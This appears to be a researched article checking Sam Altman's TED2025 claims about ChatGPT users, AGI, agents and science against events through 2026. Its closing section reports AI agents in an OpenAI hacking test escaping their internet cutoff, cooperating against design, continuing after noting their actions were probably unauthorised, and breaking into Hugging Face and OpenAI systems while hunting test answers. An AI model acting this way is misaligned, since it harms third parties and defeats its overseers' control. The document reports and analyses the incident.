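# Sam Altman's TED2025 interview: what he said about AGI and AI agents, and what happened next

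## What did Altman say at TED2025, and were his user figures right?

On 11 April 2025 Chris Anderson, the head of the conference organisation TED, interviewed Sam Altman on stage in Vancouver. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. *OpenAI's Sam Altman talks ChatGPT, AI agents and superintelligence* (2025) runs for 47 minutes. They had talked for TED once before, in the podcast episode *The race to build AI that benefits humanity with Sam Altman* (2021).

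OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By April 2025 investors valued it at $300 billion, after it raised $40 billion in what VentureBeat (2025) describes as the largest private funding round in the history of technology. Its new image generator had just gone viral, and Altman told the audience that he spent his days begging people for GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

Anderson began by showing a video and some pictures he had made with OpenAI's tools, including a Charlie Brown cartoon, and asked whether this was theft. They then discussed competition from open models, ChatGPT's growth, its new memory of past conversations, and what Altman expected next in science and software. Anderson asked about the scariest thing Altman had seen, the people who had left OpenAI's safety team, and why ChatGPT did not count as artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable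 as people across most intellectual work; there is no agreed test for it). He also asked how OpenAI could release AI agents onto the internet and keep them within limits. After they discussed regulation, Anderson asked who had given Altman the moral authority to do this work, whether power had corrupted him, and whether becoming a father had changed his view of risk. Near the end, he asked if the companies could agree to slow down, and proposed a small summit on safety limits. Altman said he would attend but cared more about what his hundreds of millions of users wanted.

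Altman and Anderson used "AI agent" to mean an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, files or code, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Anderson had already tried to book a restaurant with Operator, an early OpenAI agent, but stopped when it asked for his credit card. In agentic software engineering, an agent plans, writes, runs and corrects code with little step-by-step direction.

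Anderson also asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap open-weight model had unsettled American rivals that winter. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Altman used the looser and more common term "open source".

### Seven statements that later events can test

Most of what Altman said was opinion or too vague to check, but seven statements in the full transcript, Coconote's *AI Future and Ethics*, are specific enough to compare with what happened afterwards.

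| Subject | Altman's words | Time he allowed | What would count as coming true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic software engineering | "another move that big in the coming months" | Months | Within about a year, agents change how people make software as much as AI had changed it in the two years before |
| Proactive assistance | "proactively pushed things that help you" | "soon" | A widely used assistant brings people useful things they had not asked for |
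| Disease, and later physics | "meaningful progress against disease with AI-assisted tools" | None for disease; physics "maybe takes a little bit longer" | A treatment that AI helped to find benefits patients in trials; later, physicists accept a result that depended on AI |
| An open model from OpenAI | "better than any current open-source model out there" | None | OpenAI releases an open-weight model that outperforms the best ones available in April 2025 |
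| Public comfort with agents | "slow to get comfortable with agentic AI" | None | People hold back from giving agents their money, files and accounts, even while they use chatbots freely |
| External testing | "very advanced models have external safety testing" | None | People outside the developer routinely test the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release |
| Public preferences | "you will see us do more in that direction" | None | OpenAI asks large numbers of users what they want and changes its rules because of the answers |

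Only the first two rows give a time limit, and "soon" is a vague one. Altman could therefore most clearly have been wrong by now about the software forecast.

Altman also made some commitments more firmly than others. He promised an open model, which OpenAI had the power to deliver. On physics, he said "I hope for it". He said "we need some way" to have external testing, and that perhaps the companies could arrange it themselves, but he didn't predict that it would happen. If it never had, that would have been a failure of policy, but he could still have been right that the world needed it.

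Altman gave no date for AGI. Anderson asked whether OpenAI had a clear internal definition of it and when the company might reach it, and Altman joked that ten OpenAI researchers in a room would produce 14 definitions. When Anderson called this worrying, Altman argued that the exact moment mattered less than the fact that capabilities would keep rising afterward.

Altman also made claims about the present. Some can be checked, including his user figures. Nobody in the hall could check his statement that OpenAI was "not secretly sitting on a conscious model" or on one capable of improving itself.

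### What had doubled?

Altman measured ChatGPT's audience in weekly active users, the number of people a company counts as having used its product at least once in a week. In the usage data behind OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, sending one message in the preceding seven days is enough to count as active.

When Anderson asked how many users ChatGPT had, Altman said, "I think the last time we said was 500 million weekly actives". That figure was accurate and less than two weeks old. OpenAI had reported it at the end of March, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*.

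Anderson wanted Altman to give the number he had mentioned backstage, which Anderson had already told the audience was shocking. Anderson said Altman had told him that something had "doubled in just a few weeks". When Anderson started to say what it was, "in terms of compute or in terms of ...", Altman interrupted to point out that he had said this privately. Anderson apologised, said he had misremembered and offered to edit the line out. The audience laughed. Altman added only that "it's growing very fast".

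The transcripts differ at this point. The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI* ends Anderson's sentence with "in terms of computer", which removes the alternative he was about to offer. That transcript is a poor guide to who said what, because it also attributes to Anderson the words "all day long", which open Altman's next line about begging for GPUs. The automatic captions reproduced in TED's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Talks the Future of AI, Safety and Power* (2025) run the two voices together as "in terms of comput privately but I guess". All three versions contain some form of "compute", meaning computing power. Anderson does not say in any of them that users had doubled.

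Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman says '10% of the world now uses our systems'*, wrote that Altman had suggested that the "user base had doubled in a mere few weeks". Further down, the article correctly attributes the remark to Anderson but still takes it to be about users. That reading is understandable, since Anderson had asked about users a moment earlier, but it does not fit OpenAI's own counts. Nolan gives 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 400 million in February 2025. The published count was 500 million at the end of March, so it had grown by a quarter in a matter of weeks, which is very fast but far short of doubling.

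An unpublished surge in early April is unlikely to have doubled ChatGPT's users. Doubling from 400 million would have meant 800 million users, and doubling from 500 million would have meant a billion, but OpenAI reported 700 million in August. ChatGPT would have had to lose at least 100 million users between the interview and August, in a year when every published count went up.

Compute is more likely to have doubled than the number of users. Nolan reports that a million people signed up within one hour after the image generator came out, and generating an image generally takes more computing than a short text reply. The load on OpenAI's machines could therefore have doubled while the number of users rose much less. Altman did not confirm this on stage, and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Nolan asked. A narrower count, such as new sign-ups per day, would fit Anderson's half-sentence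 about as well.

### Ten percent of the world

Altman gave his other figure when Anderson asked how many people had left OpenAI's safety team. He said he did not know the exact number and pointed instead to the company's track record, saying that "something like 10 percent of the world uses our systems now a lot". He was using the number of users as evidence of safety, so rounding it up generously helped his argument.

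Ten percent was a generous rounding. The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025, and the 500 million users Altman had cited earlier in the interview were 6% of them. Ten percent would have been about 820 million, over 60% more. Nolan calculated approximately 800 million users from the percentage. VentureBeat reported that Altman had "revealed" 800 million weekly active users, though he never stated that figure on stage. VentureBeat doesn't explain the number, but it probably came from taking a tenth of the world's population.

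Altman's "something like 10 percent" is a fair description if he meant adults, since 500 million is nearly 9% of the world's adult population of about 5.8 billion. He also said "our systems", which includes products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and not all users of those products appear in the ChatGPT count. But he said "the world", which an audience would take to mean everybody. Weekly user figures also cannot support "a lot", because they count someone who asked one question that week the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

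Better evidence on these users came five months later. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, and estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by the end of that period. OpenAI's economic research team wrote the paper with the Harvard economist David Deming, so the company was largely measuring itself, using data that outsiders don't have. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at that point, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*. That is 12% of the world's 5.8 billion adults, so the paper's 10% looks cautious. The estimate is also the closest thing to support for what Altman had said in April, but it refers specifically to adults and to a service with 200 million more users.

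To find out what people used ChatGPT for, the researchers took a random sample of messages and classified them with automated tools, so that no researcher read a user's conversation. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes a sample of 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, all from logged-in adults on consumer plans. The sample excluded business accounts, so it probably understates the share of work use across all of OpenAI's customers.

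Within that sample of ChatGPT's consumer plans, more than 70% of use had nothing to do with work, up from 53% at the start. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming, the field whose AI tools Altman was most excited about, was a relatively small share. In OpenAI's summary, 49% of messages were "asking", 40% were "doing" (having ChatGPT draft, plan or program something) and 11% were "expressing", which covers personal reflection and play. Among users whose first names the researchers could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. Adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

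### The counts after April 2025

At its DevDay developer conference that October, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, the same figure VentureBeat had attributed to Altman six months earlier. That was twice the February count, so the doubling took about eight months, not the few weeks Nolan had reported.

By late February 2026 the count had passed 900 million, and OpenAI also reported over 50 million subscribers. Ten percent of the world's population is a little over 820 million, so Altman's remark became literally true between those two announcements, six to ten months after he made it.

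OpenAI had hoped ChatGPT would reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), following a report in The Information, put it on the verge of that figure in July 2026. At the end of that month, OpenAI announced in *Building abundant intelligence* that its models reached "more than one billion active users". The announcement didn't say whether these were weekly users, and the number covers all of OpenAI's products, including the programming agent Codex, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT app had reached one billion monthly users in May, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026). A monthly count is normally higher than a weekly one because it includes people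 who open the app only once in four weeks.

At DevDay in September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, compares this with July's figure of one billion. ChatGPT had taken about nine months to grow from 800 million to one billion, and by that comparison it added the next 200 million in two. OpenAI presented the increase as a sign that AI was moving from personal use into work, which may be right. But the apparent acceleration is somewhat doubtful, because both figures are rounded thresholds and the July figure covers a different set of products. In early December, ChatGPT still had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

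These are all OpenAI's own counts, and the number of users can exceed the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, which says that the company counts logged-in users by their login credentials and everyone else by cookies, small files that websites store in a browser. Someone with separate work and private accounts can therefore count twice, as can someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in and either switches between a phone and a laptop or clears the browser's cookies midweek. It is also unclear when OpenAI began including logged-out visitors in its announced totals, so part of the growth since April 2025 could come from a wider definition.

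No reliable public estimate of the duplicates exists. But nearly a third of the 1.2 billion weekly users would have to be people OpenAI had already counted for the true number to fall below a tenth of the world's population, which is about 830 million people in late 2026.

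## How does AI now compare with what Altman said AGI would need?

Anderson told Altman that ChatGPT already felt like a general intelligence, since he could ask it about anything and get an intelligent answer, and asked why that wasn't AGI. Altman first disputed the premise, saying the model was "still embarrassingly bad at" many things. But he didn't think fixing those would be enough, and in Coconote's transcript he gives four reasons. ChatGPT didn't keep learning after its release, and it couldn't get better at something it was weak at. It also couldn't discover new science and update its understanding or, "even if we lower the bar", do all the knowledge work a person can do at a computer.

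Altman said he might accept the last ability alone as AGI, even if the system never learned to do anything new. He gave the example of a system that could take a task from his job and complete it by clicking around the internet, calling someone and looking at his files.

Altman in effect gave two definitions of AGI, a demanding one that includes learning and discovery and a modest one about office work. He evidently expected the modest one to be easier to meet. Yet in 2026 AI helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, while it remained unclear how far people could rely on it for ordinary office work.

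OpenAI's charter gives a third definition of AGI, as highly autonomous systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). This definition covers "most" work where Altman required all of it, but it requires the system to outperform people and doesn't limit the work to computers. A system that matched an average office worker at everything would therefore pass Altman's modest test but fail the charter's, while one that outperformed everyone at 60% of paid work and was useless at the rest would pass only the charter's.

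### Fourteen definitions

After giving more than one definition of AGI himself, Altman joked that ten OpenAI researchers would give 14. Anderson objected that OpenAI couldn't say clearly what AGI was, even though it had set out to get there first and safely.

Altman expected different people to call the technology AGI at different points, and thought the real problem was keeping it safe at every step. For months he had been playing down the importance of exactly when AGI would arrive. In December 2024 he guessed that it would come sooner than most people thought "and it will matter much less", Alex Heath reported in The Verge. A month later he said of the five levels on OpenAI's scale of AI progress that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*.

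Part of this has held up well. Testing for a specific danger is more useful to a safety team than deciding whether a model is AGI. OpenAI didn't need a definition of AGI to see that GPT-6 Astra, which it launched on 3 September 2026, was dangerous. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the company put Astra in its "critical" cybersecurity category, which covers models that can potentially break into well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

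The definition of AGI also had financial consequences. Exclusivity deals from 2023 tied OpenAI to Microsoft until OpenAI officially declared that it had achieved AGI, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’*. Microsoft reportedly had its own test, which was whether a system could generate $100 billion in profits. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a loose definition and Microsoft from a strict one. The profit test had little to do with intelligence, since a mediocre system with enormous sales could pass it.

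By the time Astra launched, this clause no longer mattered. When reporters asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

Brockman had still ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* points out that OpenAI was planning a stock-market listing at the time. The launch also did not include a result on one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Because the charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, that result would have been among the most useful to outsiders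 judging Brockman's claim.

Anderson's objection looks stronger now than it did on stage. Altman was right that engineers can manage without a definition of AGI. But OpenAI asks the public to trust it because of its mission, and with a goal this vague, it can announce success whenever that is convenient.

### Work at a computer

Astra can do much of what Altman described in his example. OpenAI says Astra can draft a tax return from a wage statement, and in a video demonstration it booked a tennis court while formatting a contract and building a 3D game. According to TechSpot, it finished tasks on OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, in around 40 minutes, compared with 75 for OpenAI's Sol. OpenAI also says Astra can lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D city scene and create an animated car transmission, all in the programs professionals use.

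Demonstrations and benchmarks don't show how often someone could hand over part of a real job and use the result. When Astra launched, Axios cautioned that it remained to be seen how well the system could do such advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors. Even small error rates matter in long tasks. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and any one mistake spoils the result, it will complete only about two-thirds of its jobs correctly.

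Altman's test also required AI to do any work a person could do at a computer, and no list of successes can establish that. Better evidence would come from having experienced people judge whether they would accept AI's results on a broad sample of real tasks from many occupations. The benchmark of economic work that OpenAI left out of the launch might have helped.

Astra's launch results therefore don't show that AI meets even the lower bar. But AI is much closer to that bar than it was in April 2025, when Anderson's main test was booking a restaurant.

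### Memory and skill

Altman's first two reasons were about continual learning, a deployed system's ability to keep gaining skills from experience without its developer retraining it. OpenAI had announced better memory for ChatGPT the day before the interview. Anderson said his jaw dropped when he tried it by asking ChatGPT what it knew about him.

Remembering Anderson's interests is different from learning a skill. A chatbot with memory saves notes about its user and adds the relevant ones as extra text when a new conversation starts. The notes can save the user time, but the model's parameters don't change, so it doesn't get any better at a skill such as tax law.

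The distinction is less clear with agents, which can save a method that worked, or a short program, and reuse it the following week. To the user, this can look just like a skill. A fair test would start with a kind of task that the model does badly. One copy would practise it for some weeks without the developer retraining it, and then that copy and an unpractised one would attempt new problems of the same kind. If the practised copy did better only on problems close to its notes, it would be good at storing and retrieving methods. If it also did clearly better on unfamiliar problems, it would have the ability Altman said AGI would need.

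The nearest published evidence is about learning within a single task. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark requires a model to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. Astra scored 99.9% and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, used actions more efficiently than OpenAI's human baseline on 96% of the levels. So a current model can improve at a new task while doing it, at least in small artificial worlds, using about as few actions as people do. This is a change from the ChatGPT that Altman described. But the benchmark doesn't test whether anything Astra learned there would still help it a month later.

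No one seems to have publicly shown a general-purpose model getting much better at a job over months simply by doing it. Of Altman's requirements, this one has the least evidence of being met.

### Disease, physics and mathematics

When Anderson asked what would blow people's minds next, Altman chose AI for science. He expected progress against disease first and thought physics might take a little longer. AI has since advanced earliest and furthest in mathematics, which he didn't mention.

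Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI. In one case, Axios reports, it helped improve a result on the gaps between neighbouring prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that can be divided only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly, and mathematicians try to prove how wide or narrow the gaps can be.

The model also scored nearly 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a test of research-level mathematics, according to TechSpot. eWeek reports that 16 AI agents worked together on a research-level problem in a demonstration for customers. A high test score is weaker evidence of discovery than an improved theorem, because somebody already knows the answers to the test.

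In late November and early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026). The weaknesses posed no immediate general threat, but the National Security Agency called for a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies also moved their own deadlines up to the first half of 2027.

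Altman said ChatGPT couldn't make scientific discoveries. AI has now begun to contribute to them, if mathematics counts as science. But he also wanted the system to "update its understanding". A new proof that a model finds in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next unless someone saves it for the model or trains a later model on it, so this part of the requirement also depends on continual learning.

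Progress is slower in medicine. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is the large late-stage trial that regulators usually want to see before they approve a drug. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. The trial fits Altman's forecast of progress against disease, but it is weak evidence about the chatbots he was discussing, because work on a drug at this stage must have begun years before the interview.

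OpenAI's protein experiments are better evidence about general-purpose models. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how GPT-6 models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done with specialised biology software. For each of the five targets, laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to it. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Binding is an early step in developing a medicine, and most molecules that bind to a target never become medicines.

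AI has not yet produced anything as prominent in physics. Anderson had asked about room-temperature superconductors, materials that would carry electricity without resistance or extreme cooling. Altman said only that he didn't think the laws of physics prevented them. Nobody appears to have found one with AI. Astra set records on several physics evaluations, but doing well on an evaluation falls far short of discovering a material.

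So the order Altman gave is holding, with mathematics ahead of both. The most likely reason is how long checking takes. A computer can verify a proof soon after someone writes it down, and little is lost if it fails. A drug has to go through years of trials in patients, and someone would have to make a new superconductor in a laboratory before anyone could measure it.

### When did Altman expect AGI?

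It was unusual for Altman to give no date, but by April 2025 he had good reason to be careful. In 2024, Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025* treated an interview he gave to the start-up investor Y Combinator as a forecast for the following year. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", as Futurism reported. The same post suggested that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, according to TIME. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reports that rumours then spread online that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI, and Altman told people to calm down.

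In September 2025, Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that could do things humans can't, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026, he said in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and explained a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He acknowledged that literal AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs.

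That summer he became more definite. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said on a podcast that GPT-5.6 was already near the threshold. In August, TIME interviewed him for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). eWeek reports that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that it would call AGI. He also expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing".

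The August forecast has a deadline of 31 December 2026, but it is a weak test. OpenAI both builds the system and decides what to call it, so the forecast could come true without any new ability. According to Axios, Brockman already believed in September that the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

Altman is just as loose with "the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control. In July 2026 he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). By December he was describing it as still to come, saying on a podcast that we were "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). AI had not got worse between the two remarks, so they are poor evidence of how far it has advanced.

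### Self-improvement

At TED, Altman denied that OpenAI secretly had a model that could improve itself. People use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses, according to a comment on *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement*. In the strong sense, a model repeatedly improves itself with no human involved. In the weak sense, each generation of models helps people build the next.

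In the weak sense, it is well under way. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had aimed to build an AI system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had met this goal and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Astra was also the first model whose training OpenAI supervised with significant help from other models.

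At a Semafor event in November 2026, an interviewer asked Altman whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement. He said that, as with AGI, nobody could draw a sharp line and say it had suddenly arrived. A clip of this circulated as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现* (2026). In the rest of his answer, Altman said that OpenAI used its AI to speed up work on its next models, but that AI was absolutely not designing them without human oversight. He added that the company could have gone further, but had slowed down because it couldn't guarantee that going further would be safe.

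Altman's two denials are consistent if he meant the strong sense both times. But OpenAI didn't have what he was describing in April 2025, and by November 2026 its absence was partly OpenAI's choice. In December he said he was not very confident that "we push the button on full RSI [recursive self-improvement] and nothing goes wrong." Outsiders can't easily judge how much OpenAI is holding back. Its target date for an automated AI researcher was still more than a year away, so it may not yet have been able to hand over the whole job anyway.

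## Did the agents he forecast arrive, and did safety set their pace?

In Coconote's transcript, Altman predicts that software will change as much in the next few months as it had in the previous two years. The coding tools arrived within that time. Anthropic had already released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, five days after the interview, and on 16 May it released a version of Codex that worked through tasks by itself in the cloud. GitHub and Google released their own coding agents within the following week.

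The tools' effect on the work is harder to judge. Anderson had heard engineers say they could now do in an afternoon what would once have taken two years, and Altman called this one of his big "feel the AGI" moments. At the time, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was running a trial of how AI affected developers' speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers 246 real tasks on projects they had known for about five years on average, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still thought it had made them 20% faster.

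The trial was small, and AI helps people less when they know their code that well. Most of them also used it inside a code editor rather than handing over whole tasks. So the result counts more against Altman's remark that software development had "already been pretty transformed" than against his forecast. It is also a good reason to distrust stories about doing years of work in an afternoon, because these developers couldn't tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

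METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. In February 2026 it estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR suspected the real gain was larger because some developers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. These choices made the estimates unreliable, but they also suggest that many developers had changed how they worked by then.

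Altman was probably right about the process of creating software, though the change took closer to a year than a few months. He didn't say that the world would get much more useful software as a result, and METR's trials can't show whether it has, because they measured how long tasks took and not what reached users. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and persuade others to use it, and writing code faster doesn't help with any of these.

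### From Operator to dots

Altman was vaguer about personal agents. He imagined ChatGPT eventually listening to its user throughout the day and becoming an "extension of yourself". He also thought people would "soon" have helpful things "proactively pushed" to them without having to ask.

Operator, which Anderson had tried, carried out errands in a web browser, but only the ones users gave it. OpenAI had released it in January 2025 to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. ChatGPT agent replaced it that July, combining the browser with research tools, but people still had to give it each task. Pulse, released in September 2025, five months after the interview, was the first of these products to start work without being asked. It did research overnight, based on a user's chats and, if they allowed it, their calendar and email, and presented the results in the morning. Only the most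 expensive plan included Pulse, and it could only give users information.

Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, can also act. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe them as always-on agents that keep working between conversations. The user sets a goal, connects apps and defines what the dot may do alone. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud. Since late October, dots have also texted some American subscribers updates they didn't request. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced a wider release on 2 December, promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices that a television its owner bought some weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and requests a refund once the owner approves.

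Reporters who tried dots were impressed. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) reports having been one of the biggest sceptics about agents, but getting useful observations from a dot after setting it up, without typing anything else. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, estimated that his dot did about two hours of work for some 15 minutes of his effort, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The dot turned down a radio appearance that clashed with his schedule and found the lease and budget papers he needed for an insurance form.

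At TED, Anderson brought up the film *Her*, in which an AI reads a man's emails, decides he is a good writer and persuades a publisher to take him on. Altman didn't think it would happen exactly like that, and it hasn't. But with Newton's permission, his dot emailed his speaking agent about a scheduling conflict.

So "proactively pushed" describes dots well, and Altman was right about the technology if "soon" can mean 17 months. But there is no public count of how many people use dots, and two journalists' satisfaction with them doesn't show how widely they are used. Before December, a personal dot required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). The cheaper Plus plan now includes dots, but the free plan doesn't.

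"Extension of yourself" fits less well. A dot has access to the data in the apps its owner connects, which can include medical records, but it doesn't listen all day. OpenAI has given it a name, a fuzzy cartoon body and a computer, and plans to give it an email address. That makes it more like an employee, and people are used to deciding how much an employee may do without asking.

### Were people slow to get comfortable?

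Altman expected people to be "slow to get comfortable with agentic AI", as they had been with paying online. He remembered refusing to put his credit card on the internet because his parents had convinced him that someone would read the number. People relaxed after companies built anti-fraud systems.

OpenAI has since built something close to what he described. ChatGPT Wallet, introduced on 13 November 2026, lets a dot buy things without seeing the owner's card. The owner reviews the seller, the items and the total, then approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. The dot pays with a substitute card number. Wallet would have met at least part of Anderson's objection to giving Operator his card. It launched 19 months after the interview, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States.

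Usage also suggests that he was right. Press reports in September 2026 put ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's main agent products at the time, at more than 35 million weekly users, or about 3% of ChatGPT's total. By that figure, most weekly ChatGPT users don't give it long tasks.

Distrust is only one possible reason, though. Many people have no task for an agent, and others don't want to pay for one. OpenAI offers its newest Work and Codex models mainly to its more than 100 million paying customers. If most of the 35 million pay, about a third of the people who could easily use these agents already use them every week. That would be fairly quick adoption for products of this kind.

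Some of those who have started seem comfortable enough. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 70% of people using ChatGPT's health feature let it use their connected health data without asking each time. OpenAI then changed the default for new health connections so that ChatGPT can take low-risk actions without asking. But people who connect medical records to a chatbot are unusually trusting, so the figure is weak evidence about everyone else. Altman's forecast looks right for the public as a whole, but probably too cautious for a large minority.

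### Trust as a brake

Part of Altman's case that agents would be safe was that people would be cautious about using them. He called agents the most interesting and consequential safety challenge OpenAI had yet faced, because an AI system with access to someone's computer can do much more damage by mistake than one that only answers questions. But he said nobody would use an agent they thought might empty their bank account or delete their data, so a good product was a safe product, and OpenAI was "gated" on its ability to make agents people could trust. On this view, the company doesn't have to choose between safety and sales, because it can't sell agents until they are safe.

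Altman also argued that releasing systems step by step lets OpenAI get feedback "while the stakes are relatively low" and find problems before they become dangerous. He offered OpenAI's safety record as evidence that this policy, called iterative deployment, worked.

Anderson said that the power of these systems was growing exponentially, so a good track record with weak systems proved little about strong ones. He wanted to know that "the pieces are in place to shut things down quickly" if OpenAI saw a danger. Altman agreed that this mattered, but said a company has to care about safety throughout that growth and can't start once the model is already very smart.

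Anderson also saw a problem with relying on customers. When Altman pointed out that anyone could decline to use an agent and phone the restaurant, Anderson replied that somebody else might tell one to rewrite the internet. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone other than the person who chose to use the product. A customer's fear for their own bank account gives OpenAI a reason to protect that account, but much less reason to protect a stranger's. Altman accepted that agents would be "clicking around the internet" whether or not everyone was comfortable with it, but he didn't explain what would protect people who hadn't chosen to use them.

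### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real-world case of a loss of control, which AI researchers had long worried about.

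The models were looking for the answers to their test, and no one had told them to attack anybody. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents working on these caused most of the trouble, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that should have been working separately began to cooperate. Some noted in their written reasoning that what they were doing was probably unauthorised, and a few of those went ahead anyway. Many already had the correct answer but kept going because they wrongly thought the grading required more, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

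OpenAI first treated this mainly as a security problem, but its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the intrusion to misalignment. This means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. The agents obtained some private data and many credentials, but OpenAI's customers and products were unaffected. Booth considers the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and adds that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

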